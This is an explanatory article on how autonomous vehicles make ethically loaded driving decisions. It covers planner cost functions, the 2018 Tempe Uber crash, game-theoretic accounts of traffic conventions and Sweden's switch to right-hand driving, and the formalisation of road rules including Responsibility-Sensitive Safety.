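# Ethical decisions and norms of cooperation in autonomous vehicles

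## How an autonomous vehicle decides what to do

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is driven entirely by software, with no human ready to take over, at least under set conditions. These usually include a mapped area and often limits on weather or road type. Most AVs that carry the public are robotaxis, driverless cars that people hail through an app. They share the street with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who follow traffic law but also many customs that aren't in the law, such as waving another driver out of a side street.

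People rarely notice the ethical side of driving because they drive without much thought. Someone who passes a waiting pedestrian at full speed saves a few seconds but puts the pedestrian at slight risk. In an AV, engineers make such trade-offs in advance, either by writing them into the software or by choosing what the software learns from. These trade-offs affect even ordinary decisions, such as how to approach a crossing when a pedestrian at the kerb might step out.

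### Driver assistance and driverless service

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to what the human still has to do. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but at both levels the driver must watch the road. A Level 3 driver may look away but must take over when the system alerts them. Level 4 software drives by itself within set conditions and can stop the car safely if nobody responds. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere in any conditions, but none exists. Today's AVs are therefore Level 4 vehicles, and anything lower is driver assistance or close to it. Brand names can obscure this distinction, as when Tesla uses "Full Self-Driving" for a Level 2 system that private owners have to supervise and "unsupervised Full Self-Driving" for the software in its driverless taxis.

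If Level 2 software misses a pedestrian at a crossing, the driver is supposed to brake, but an AV has no driver ready to do so.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading American operator. It serves 15 US cities (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, 2026). Its paid rides passed 500,000 a week earlier in 2026, up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (TechCrunch, cited in UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). In California, regulator's data show 1,528,823 rides in September and 33.3 million miles over the third quarter, nearly half of them with no rider aboard (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Waymo's cars currently keep to surface streets. California barred them from its freeways on 11 November because they had repeatedly entered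 roadworks, and the company then paused freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

Tesla is smaller, but it is hard to say by how much. It had 1,556 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles on 25 November, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. Miles are a better guide, because a registered car may not be carrying anyone, as Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) pointed out. Tesla logged 608,130 miles with no safety monitor aboard between late January and mid-October in Dallas, its second-busiest city by that measure.

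Apollo Go, the robotaxi arm of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the most prominent operator outside the United States. 杨 (2026) reported in *百度Q3财报*, a DoNews article on Baidu's results, that Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. The 30 cities include test sites such as London and Hong Kong. Apollo Go carries paying passengers without a driver in Dubai and also runs a fully driverless service in Shenzhen.

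When a car meets something its software cannot resolve, such as a lorry unloading across the lane, it can stop and call a remote assistant. This person, in an operations centre, looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a way round, while the software continues to steer and brake. (A remote driver, by contrast, operates the car itself over a data link.) Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops for Waymo in California in the third quarter, about 4 for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. Remote assistance does little for the pedestrian at the kerb, because the car would be past the crossing by the time the assistant had taken in the scene.

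### From the sensors to the brakes

An autonomous vehicle first detects what is around it. Cameras, and in most designs radar and lidar (which measures distance with pulses of laser light), send signals to software that produces a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle". A stored map supplies much of the other information the vehicle uses. In Autoware, an open-source driving program, the crosswalk rule works only if someone has drawn the crossing on the map, according to the Autoware tutorial *Crosswalk attribute*.

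The software then predicts one or more likely paths for each object, based on where it has been and where objects with that label usually go. For the pedestrian, it might predict one path that stays on the kerb and one that crosses.

Then the planner, the part of the software that compares possible paths and speeds and picks one, generates candidates. The car could hold its speed, ease off, or stop short of the crossing. Many planners score each candidate with a cost function, a formula that adds up the things engineers want less of:

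cost = (w₁ × collision risk) + (w₂ × rule violations) + (w₃ × delay) + (w₄ × discomfort)

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The w's are weights that set how much each item counts, and the vehicle chooses the candidate with the lowest total. An invented example shows how much this choice depends on the weights. It adds 1 point for each second of delay, leaves out rule violations, and assumes that every collision does the same harm, so it needs only one collision weight.

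| Candidate | Chance of hitting the pedestrian | Delay and discomfort | Total if a collision costs 100 | Total if it costs 1,000 | Total if it costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 1% | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Ease off | 0.1% | 4 | 4.1 | 5 | 14 |
| Stop | about 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the lowest weight the car sails through, with the middle one it slows, and with the highest it stops. The street, the pedestrian and the forecast are identical in all three cases. All that changed is the rate at which the formula exchanges a stranger's safety for a passenger's time. (How such a formula should treat several people at once is a harder matter, and belongs with the ethics of sharing risk.)

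Finally the control software turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the whole cycle starts again with fresh sensor data, many times a second. The repetition matters. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objected that public debate treats an AV as if it faced one choice with known outcomes, when it really makes a long run of choices under uncertainty. The model she thought most likely to describe it is the partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP the true state of the world (will this person cross?) is hidden, so the system keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it with every observation. A policy is a rule that maps beliefs to actions. The best policy from a starting belief b₀ is the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

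V(b₀) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ is a number below 1

This explains why careful drivers slow down early. They lose a second but have more time to find out what the pedestrian is going to do. A planner that scored only the present moment would count the lost second but not the value of that information. As Roff notes, exact solutions take too much computing, so engineers simplify the model, and a simplified model isn't guaranteed to pick the best action.

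### Where the values sit in a written planner

Autoware's *Crosswalk* documents a planner that, instead of adding up weighted costs, compares how long the car and the pedestrian will each take to reach the point where their paths meet. In the example settings plotted on the page, the car goes first only if it would arrive more than 4 seconds before the pedestrian. It carries on behind the pedestrian without planning a stop only if the pedestrian would arrive more than 13 seconds before the car. Otherwise, it stops. A car 40 metres from the meeting point and travelling at 10 metres per second would arrive in 4 seconds, so it would stop for a pedestrian who is 3 seconds away but go ahead of one who is 9 seconds away. If the first margin were cut from 4 seconds to 2, the car would also go ahead of a pedestrian who is 7 seconds away. This engineering setting therefore also determines how close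 a pass pedestrians have to put up with.

If a person stands near the crossing without walking, the Autoware car also waits for a set time and then goes, because otherwise it might wait indefinitely. An optional setting cancels the stop if it would require braking harder than a limit someone has chosen. There is a case for such limits, since hard braking can hurt passengers and cause a rear-end crash.

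A fatal crash shows how a few of these choices can combine. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was not an AV in the strict sense, because it had an operator whose job was to take over in an emergency. But she was looking down and the software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did almost to the tenth of a second.

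The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet away from her. Basic kinematics gives a stopping distance of roughly 140 feet within the system's own braking limits, but the car did not brake then because the software did not predict that she would cross its path.

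The engineers' assumptions about other people were part of the problem. The software assigned pedestrians near a crosswalk the goal of crossing, but assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It could still predict a midblock crossing from someone's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, which it never did in Tempe. Investigators quoted in Fortune (2019) said more bluntly that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Signs at the site prohibited crossing, so the design in effect relied on people obeying them.

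Autoware makes a milder version of the same assumption. When the pedestrian light is red, its prediction software does not forecast the movement of nearby pedestrians, according to the package notes on ROS Index, a catalogue of robotics software, and the crosswalk module does not give way to them. But the module can slow the car where something hides part of a crossing, in case a pedestrian is there. It looks for blind spots within a distance equal to the car's time to the crossing multiplied by an assumed walking speed. If the car is 5 seconds away, an assumed speed of 1 metre per second gives a distance of 5 metres, while 3 metres per second, about right for a running child, gives 15 metres.

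The Tempe software also needed a high degree of confidence before it would brake hard. It placed the woman in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a gentle manoeuvre to avoid her. In such cases the system was designed to delay braking for 1 second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software calculated that even full braking could not prevent the crash. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake at the maximum allowed even when this can only reduce the severity of a crash.

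A car should not brake at the first hint of danger, because false alarms are a real problem. Autoware's sensing software, for example, sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a person, so its engineers added an option that makes the car ignore newly detected, stationary "pedestrians" at crossings with traffic lights. Setting any such threshold to reduce needless stops makes the car more likely to miss a real person. This shifts risk from the passengers and the driver behind, who bear most of the harm from needless stops, to the pedestrian, who bears nearly all of the harm from a missed detection.

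Training examples affect even a planner whose rules are all written by hand, because the software that identifies objects for it was usually trained on pictures that people had labelled. Those pictures can easily include too few mixed cases, such as a person on foot pushing a bicycle, though such a shortage may or may not have contributed to the Tempe crash.

### When one network replaces the parts

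In a different design, a single neural network performs most or all of the sequence, taking in sensor data and producing a path or steering and braking commands. There may be no separate forecast of the pedestrian to inspect and no 4-second margin to adjust. The system's decisions still reflect values, but these are set through training.

In imitation learning, a system learns to reproduce recorded human behaviour, so the values come from the recordings. If most of the recorded drivers roll past people waiting at the kerb, the network will tend to do the same. Engineers can drop the worst drivers from the data or show the network extra examples of drivers who stop, and either change is a decision about what good driving is. In reinforcement learning, the values come from the reward signal, which the system learns from as it tries different actions. A bonus for progress and a penalty for collisions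 have much the same effect as the weights in the table above, but the engineer finds out only after training how the ratio between them affects the vehicle's behaviour at a crossing.

Roff writes that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help." Somebody has to specify what counts as success before a system can learn to achieve it, so she directs moral questions to the engineers who choose the objectives, not to the car. She adds that a learning system may behave unpredictably when it encounters something entirely new.

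A single network can, however, pick up cues that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a glance over the shoulder or a foot already off the kerb, and written rules have gaps too, such as the missing goal for pedestrians in Tempe. Designers can also combine the two approaches by letting written checks overrule a learned planner. But a learned planner is harder to inspect. An outsider can read in a settings file how long an Autoware car waits for a hesitant pedestrian, whereas with a learned planner she has to measure the wait over many such encounters, in simulation or on a test track.

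## How road rules reduce risk by coordinating drivers

A planner can forecast what other people will do largely because they follow rules. On a two-lane road, an oncoming car could physically be on either side, and a driver who had to guess would slow almost to a stop each time. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, imagined drivers getting out to negotiate which side each would take whenever two vehicles met. A shared rule makes that negotiation unnecessary and removes most of the risk.

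### Keeping to one side

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of how such rules work in his book *Convention* (1969). He started from coordination problems, in which people do best by matching their actions and more than one way of matching would work. The textbook example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Americans drive on the right and the British on the left, and Lepore and Stone point out in *David Lewis on Convention* that either side works equally well as long as everyone agrees.

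Lewis described these problems using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose two oncoming drivers score 1 each if they pass safely and 0 each if they meet head-on. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. Both outcomes give the drivers the same scores, so a driver can only choose a side based on what she expects the other driver to do.

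To see how much a shared expectation is worth, suppose that every driver keeps right with probability q, independently of the others. Two drivers conflict if one keeps right and the other keeps left. This can happen in two ways, each with probability q(1 − q), so:

chance of conflict = 2q(1 − q)

| Share of drivers keeping right (q) | Chance that two drivers conflict | Chance for a driver who keeps right | Chance for a driver who keeps left |
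|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% | 30% | 70% |
| 90% | 18% | 10% | 90% |
| 99% | about 2% | 1% | 99% |

The formula ignores the fact that some of these conflicts would end in a swerve instead of a crash. Even so, conflicts fall from one in two meetings to about one in fifty without any driver becoming more skilful. The arithmetic also explains why the pattern maintains itself. Once more than half of drivers keep right, keeping right is the safer choice for each of them, and its safety advantage grows as more drivers do it.

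Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, has five conditions. A regularity is a convention in some group if, whenever the situation recurs, everyone conforms to it and everyone expects everyone else to. They must also have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and prefer that everyone conform provided that at least all but one do. Finally, there must be some other regularity that they would have preferred on the same terms, which is what makes a convention arbitrary. All of this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. (Lewis settled on a looser version that allows for the occasional driver on the wrong side.)

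People can reach a convention without discussing it. In *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, Guala describes a laboratory game in which groups of three, unable to communicate, each chose a red or a blue button and earned money only if all three matched. Red was on the left of the screen, where people tend to look first. Of 141 players, 93 chose it in the first round, and groups were twice as likely to end up with red as with blue. After matching once, the great majority of players repeated their choice. Lewis thought that real conventions persist through precedent in much the same way. In Guala's example, Italians keep right because other Italians have been doing so and they don't want to crash. Hardly any of them are thinking about the police.

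### How countries settle on a side, and change it

Nobody is sure why some places began on the left and others on the right. Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, repeats some common guesses, such as that riders wanted their sword hand free, or that coachmen on a seat kept left while postilions, who rode one of the horses, kept right. The earliest law he lists is from Saxony in 1736. Piatecki, in *Pourquoi conduit-on à droite*, treats keeping left as the original norm and reports that some people attribute the change to French revolutionaries who wanted to break with old customs.

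In Young's theory, the original reason for a convention hardly matters. Conventions often grow from accumulated precedents, a process he models as partly random. His example is the side of the road used in different parts of Europe. This process can easily leave neighbours with different rules. According to Marginal Revolution's *Switching conventions* (2004), Quebec and Ontario originally kept right while British Columbia kept left, and Canada began moving to a single side only in the 1920s.

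Differences in road rules between neighbouring countries do little harm while few people cross the border. In the 1950s Swedes kept left, while drivers in Norway and Finland kept right. About 1.5 million vehicles crossed Sweden's border in 1955, and officials expected 15 to 20 million by 1970. Crashes involving Swedish vehicles abroad or foreign vehicles in Sweden were rising faster than the number of crossings. Yet in a 1955 referendum 83% voted to keep left, which makes sense on Lewis's account, because the old rule worked well for people who seldom left the country. Parliament approved the switch to the right anyway in 1963. The delay raised the cost of switching from an estimated 16 million kronor in 1943 to over 600 million, or about $120 million, by 1967.

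No driver could have made the switch alone, and a gradual switch would have put the country in the top row of the table for a time. So the government set the change for 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967 and stopped most traffic for the five hours before it. Workers had already painted white road markings beside the old yellow ones, and drivers were to follow the yellow until the change and the white afterwards. Officials decided not to let people practise, because in simulations drivers who had tried driving on the right and then gone back to the left made more mistakes. Nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings in the first days.

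Baldwin reports that in the first two months after the switch, fatal crashes were well below the seasonal average and total crashes were about average, although injuries to people on bicycles and mopeds were above average in the first few weeks. Rare Historical Photos, a popular history site and a weaker source, gives 125 crashes for the first Monday, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. The improvement may not have lasted. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes*, motor insurance claims fell by 40% at first, but accidents returned to their previous level over the next six weeks and were at that level in 1969.

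The obvious explanation for the improvement in road safety after Sweden switched to driving on the right is that nervous people drive carefully. Sweden had also cut its speed limits, for instance from 50 to 40 kilometres per hour in towns. Both effects would fade as drivers relaxed and the limits rose again. But the switch may also have had a lasting benefit. When Sweden drove on the left, most of its cars had the steering wheel on the left too, so drivers sat next to the kerb and had a poor view for overtaking. Rösel, who studied the switch, told Popular Science that this mismatch had raised crash risk by about a third, and he credited the improvement to the change of side, not the lower speeds.

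Rösel's estimate can be right even if the number of crashes returned to its old level, because that number also depends on how much people drive. But the estimate assumes that other European countries are a fair comparison for Sweden. Baldwin, who was in Stockholm for the change, doubted that anyone could isolate its effect there, because the city had rearranged so many streets at the same time. It is safer to conclude that a whole population can change a convention overnight without a surge in deaths. The long-run benefit is less certain, and it depended on the cars Swedes drove. Unlike in Lewis's game, left and right weren't interchangeable in Sweden, because the country was full of left-hand-drive cars and its neighbours drove on the right.

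Expectations also changed faster than reflexes. The average driver slipped back into left-hand habits at least once, and by late October about twice as many pedestrians were looking the wrong way first as before the change. (Habit is also the subject of Hodgson and Knudsen (2003), in *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, who studied it with simulated agents.)

### Two cars at a junction

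Two drivers who meet head-on want the same outcome, but the interests of two who reach a crossroads together differ slightly because each would rather go first. Suppose the payoffs at the crossroads are as follows, with driver A's listed first.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If driver A goes and driver B yields, neither gains by changing their choice alone, and the same is true if B goes and A yields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of situation, in which interests are partly shared and partly opposed, an impure coordination problem. The drivers need to settle on one of the two outcomes, but without a rule they can't tell which.

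There is another equilibrium, in which both act at random. Let p be the probability that B goes. If A goes, she crashes with probability p and gets through with probability 1 − p, so her average score is:

−10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 11p

If A yields, she scores 0 whatever B does. If she goes, she averages 1 − 11p, where p is the probability that B goes, so the two options are equally good when p = 1/11. The same is true for B, so if each goes with probability 1/11, neither can do better by changing. In an average 121 meetings, both go and crash in 1, both wait in 100, and only one goes in 20. Each driver averages 0, no better than if she had always yielded. If a crash scored −1,000 instead of −10, the drivers would crash only about once in a million meetings, but both would wait 99.8% of the time and they would still average 0.

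A traffic light can coordinate the two drivers. Half the time it is green for A and red for B, and the other half it is the reverse. If both obey it, they never crash, and each scores 1 on green and 0 on red, an average of 0.5. A driver facing red expects the other to go, so going too would change her score from 0 to −10. A driver facing green expects the other to stop, so waiting would lose her the 1 point she gets by going. The game theorist Robert Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium, in which people tie their choices to a shared signal and none of them gains by ignoring her part of it. Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf argued that conventions in general are correlated equilibria.

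A priority rule can also coordinate drivers without any equipment, since both drivers can see which vehicle is on the other's right. Sweden reversed its priority rule on the morning it switched to driving on the right, so drivers who had yielded to vehicles on their left now yielded to those on their right.

Both devices depend on drivers trusting each other to obey them. With the payoffs above, going on green is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 11 drivers facing red will run the light. If a crash has a payoff of −1,000, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. The argument for stopping at red fails at an empty junction, because a driver who can see that nobody is coming loses nothing by going.

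A traffic light doesn't have to be fair for drivers to obey it. If the main road has a green light 80% of the time, drivers there get an average payoff of 0.8 and drivers on the side road get 0.2, yet nobody gains by disobeying. This explains why people accept a signal once it is in place, but not who should have to wait.

### Rules that self-interest does not sustain

A driver who keeps to the wrong side of the road is among the first to suffer for it. Young describes rules like keeping to one side as self-enforcing "at a primary level". Speed limits and drink-driving laws, by contrast, are mainly meant to stop people from imposing risk on others. Someone who speeds past a school gets home sooner, while the children bear most of the added danger. These rules also aren't arbitrary in Lewis's sense, since the opposite rules wouldn't serve a society equally well. Courtesies, such as letting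 someone merge from a side street, need another explanation. The driver who gives way loses a few seconds and can't expect the favour back, because she will probably never meet the other driver again.

Speeding fits a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two drivers score 2 each if both are careful and 1 each if both drive fast. If only one drives fast, she scores 3 and the careful driver scores 0. Each driver does better by driving fast whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. Guala uses the same numbers to show how sanctions can change the best choice. If a fine, a reproach or a guilty conscience cuts the lone speeder's score from 3 to 0, the best response to a careful driver is to be careful too.

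To deter speeding, a sanction must be likely as well as unpleasant. A driver who speeds while others are careful gains 1 point over driving carefully, so if the police catch one speeder in ten, the penalty must exceed 10 points. In Guala's numbers, the sanction falls only on a driver who speeds while others are careful, so if everyone drives fast, driving fast remains an equilibrium. Disapproval often works this way, because drivers seldom criticize one another for doing what they all do.

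British authorities tolerate some speeding, according to *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021). Speed cameras make punishment more likely, and the paper cites a finding that they reduced crashes causing death or serious injury by over a third. But they remain unpopular, and vandals damaged more than half of France's speed cameras during the *gilets jaunes* protests of 2018 and 2019.

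Many road rules both protect people directly and coordinate drivers. A 30 mph limit protects pedestrians and makes drivers easier to predict by keeping them at similar speeds, though the choice of 30 over 31 is close to arbitrary.

An AV planner that optimized only for its passengers' safety and time would still keep to the correct side of the road, because the alternative is a head-on crash. But it would slow down near a school or let a van merge only if its cost function or training gave some weight to other people or to the rules themselves.

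### Whether a convention obliges anyone

In Lewis's account, drivers keep right because it suits them. Margaret Gilbert and other philosophers objected that this leaves out something essential, since people generally think that one *ought* to follow a convention and criticise those who don't. Lewis answered that a driver who keeps right does what serves her own preferences and what other people want and reasonably expect of her, and that other things being equal, one ought to act that way. He added that others will think badly of her if she breaks the convention. Gilbert replied that this shows only that conventions tend to acquire moral force, not that this force is part of what a convention is.

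Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, keep Lewis's basic idea of a convention but reject his claim that every convention is also a norm. They imagine friends who meet for lunch every Friday and who dislike obligations so much that they would stop enjoying it if any of them felt bound to come. The lunch is a convention, but it involves no obligation. They argue that even the convention of driving on one side of the road could survive if everybody stopped believing in obligations of any kind. A social norm, by contrast, can survive even when most people secretly break it, because it consists of people accepting a rule and being ready to criticise those who break it. On this view, conventions mainly help people coordinate, while norms make them accountable to one another.

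Guala investigated the dispute with a laboratory experiment in which groups of three played nine rounds of a colour-matching game. One player in each group then learned privately that in the tenth round she could earn 300 tokens by abandoning the group's colour, leaving the other two with nothing. If she stuck to it, all three would earn 200. Only 29% abandoned the colour, compared with 68% of people who faced the same choice in a single round with no shared history. Guala concludes that playing together creates a pressure to conform, beyond self-interest and ordinary decency, that Lewis's model does not account for.

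The difference is large, but its cause is less clear. Nine rounds of earning money together might make people fonder of their partners without making them feel bound by a colour convention. Drivers also mostly meet strangers, so the pressure that builds up in a small group may be weaker on the road. Still, Guala's result is compatible with Southwood and Eriksson's argument, because a convention can exist without any sense of obligation, and people who share one may still come to feel obliged. That feeling is useful because it gives the driver at the empty junction a reason to wait for green.

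An autonomous vehicle can follow a convention without any sense of obligation. But people can't shame it for cutting in, so they have to direct the criticism that would restrain a human driver at the company responsible for the vehicle.

### Physical limits, law, advice and custom

Tennant and colleagues divide the sources of order on the road into four layers. The first is physics, which limits what vehicles can do. Above it are laws about what people must do, official advice about what they should do, and customs about what they tend to do. Engineers can move a rule between layers. For example, a speed bump makes a legal speed limit more like a physical one.

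Britain's Highway Code, the official handbook for road users, combines law and advice. Breaking a rule that contains "must" is a criminal offence. Rules that contain "should" are advisory, but ignoring one is likely to count against a road user if a dispute reaches court. The transport minister introduced the first edition in 1931 as "a code of good manners".

Drivers' customs often differ from both the law and official advice. The Code tells drivers to flash their headlights only to show that they are there, but many British drivers flash to invite someone to go first, and others do it when tailgating to make the car in front move over. The same signal can mean opposite things, and drivers work out which from the situation. In an earlier survey by Tennant, 88% of 8,971 people in 15 countries agreed that the road has unwritten rules. An engineer at a self-driving company asked the team how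 anyone could formalise these rules well enough to code them.

British governments relied mostly on courtesy until 1930, when public anger over road deaths, especially those of children, pushed them to make more detailed rules. Even so, the new act abolished speed limits, and Parliament did not restore one in towns until 1934. After the Second World War, changes to the law tended to follow rises in road deaths, which peaked at 7,985 in Great Britain in 1966. A drink-drive limit was introduced in 1967.

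Motorists did much to shape the rules of the road. Mervyn O'Gorman, the architect of the Highway Code, was vice-chairman of the Royal Automobile Club and argued for tolerance of speeding drivers and more control over how pedestrians crossed. The historian Peter Norton found that most pedestrians in the United States gave up the roadway to cars as a practical necessity, which then helped those who claimed that pedestrians didn't belong there. Critics used the word "jaywalkers" for pedestrians who kept crossing as before.

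The junction game helps to explain how this happened. Having the car go and the pedestrian wait is as stable as the reverse, but a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more, so the driver is better placed to insist on going first. Custom came to favour drivers, and law later confirmed much of it. The imbalance persists even where the law favours pedestrians. They tend to hurry over crossings where they have the right of way, and studies that Tennant and colleagues cite found that drivers in some places are less likely to yield if their car is expensive or if the pedestrian belongs to certain racial groups.

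Tennant and colleagues worry that AVs could once again shift more of the effort of coordinating onto pedestrians. Some promoters have already argued that pedestrians should behave more predictably, or even carry radio tags that a car's sensors can detect. Either measure might well reduce collisions, since every road rule depends on predictability. But if cars came to rely on the tags, anyone without a working one would be in greater danger than before.

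## Writing road rules into driving software

Traffic law uses vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance". Human drivers learn to do this without defining the distance in metres, but software needs the rule expressed in terms of position, velocity and acceleration. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first wrote each rule in abstract form, then replaced its terms one at a time with measurable ones. They used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the replacements and to generate code that monitors whether a vehicle is obeying the rules.

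### From a legal sentence to a formula

One road rule requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. A programmer has to decide what the rule doesn't specify, such as which vehicle is "ahead" when a vehicle is halfway between two lanes, how suddenly the vehicle ahead might brake, and how long the driver has to restore the gap if it becomes too short.

Researchers often write the answers in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually". A simplified, invented version of the rule looks like this:

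G [ (ahead(x) ∧ same_lane(x)) → gap(x) > d_safe ]

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". So at every moment, if vehicle x is ahead in the same lane, the gap to it must exceed the safe distance. Terms like same_lane(x) are predicates, which are true-or-false tests that the software runs on its sensor data.

This version has an obvious flaw. If another driver cuts in 10 metres ahead, the AV breaks the rule at once through no fault of its own. Metric temporal logic, which can express durations, allows an exception:

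G [ (ahead(x) ∧ same_lane(x) ∧ ¬cut_in_within_3s(x)) → gap(x) > d_safe ]

The sign ¬ means "not", so the formula now gives the AV 3 seconds to drop back. A law that requires only a safe distance doesn't set a time limit, so whoever writes the formula has to find or invent one.

Court decisions can help in writing road rules into software. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues) bases its motorway rules on the German Road Traffic Regulation, the international Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and court judgments. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) covers German rules for junctions with traffic lights, priority signs or neither, using predicates that other countries could reuse. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll,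 2020) formalizes rules for dual carriageways and tests the formulas on a public dataset.

A formula can also produce a score. If the safe distance is 40 metres, a gap of 45 scores 5 and a gap of 35 scores −5, so a planner can use a falling score to predict a breach. *μDrive* (2024) uses scores of this kind, called robustness values, and counts zero or below as a violation. In two of its test scenarios, the driving software Apollo crashed at a junction because it failed to yield. One of the rules it broke lets vehicles go on green but forbids turning vehicles from obstructing pedestrians or traffic going straight on. Apollo gave way when μDrive intervened.

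In *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*, Ma and Yu (2023) added a system that detects and corrects potential violations, and the vehicle's overall compliance rate rose from 13.85% to 84.46%. The low starting rate is unsurprising, since a planner that mainly avoids collisions does little to follow other traffic rules. Ma and Yu argue that breaking those rules confuses human drivers and may cause accidents.

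Writing formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models, the software behind chatbots. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a tool that uses models such as GPT-4 to translate German law and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) instead translates into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives driving requirements for particular scenarios from the law.

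The 2025 review also describes a system that retrieves the rules relevant to a situation and passes them to a language model, which separates legal requirements from safety advice and evaluates the possible actions. This could handle situations that no formula covers. But a lawyer can check a translated formula once, before any car uses it, whereas a model that interprets the law during a drive might get it wrong at any junction.

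### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The formulas above do not specify the safe distance. One well-known way to calculate it is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a driving-technology company then owned by Intel. They wanted to judge an AV's decisions without waiting for crash statistics. Human driving causes a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and they assumed society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planner's code would mean starting again.

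No AV can avoid every crash. If it is boxed in on a motorway and a neighbour swerves into it, there may be nothing it can do. RSS has the narrower aim that an AV should never cause a crash and should compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. It offers a mathematical reading of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and it starts from five common-sense rules:

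1. Don't hit someone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another.

For the first rule, RSS imagines that the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might, while the AV behind is still speeding up. The minimum safe gap is:

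d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here v is the AV's speed, u is the leader's speed and ρ is the AV's response time. The AV accelerates at no more than a during the response time and then brakes at no less than b, while the leader brakes at no more than c. The first two terms give the distance the AV covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the leader's braking distance. If the total is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

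Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and the AV's response time is 1 second. It might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and will brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the leader will brake at no more than 8 m/s². The gap must then be:

20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

If the AV can count on braking at 6 m/s², the third term falls from 60.5 to 40.3 and the gap to 36.3 metres.

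RSS defines a situation as dangerous when the gap drops below the minimum, and the AV must then make a proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe. The car in front must not brake harder than c.

The proof that this works is by induction. If the gap is safe now, it would have to shrink to d_min before the AV could hit the leader. At that distance, the AV has just enough room for the proper response, even if the leader brakes at its limit. The AV therefore either regains a safe gap or stops in time, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks.

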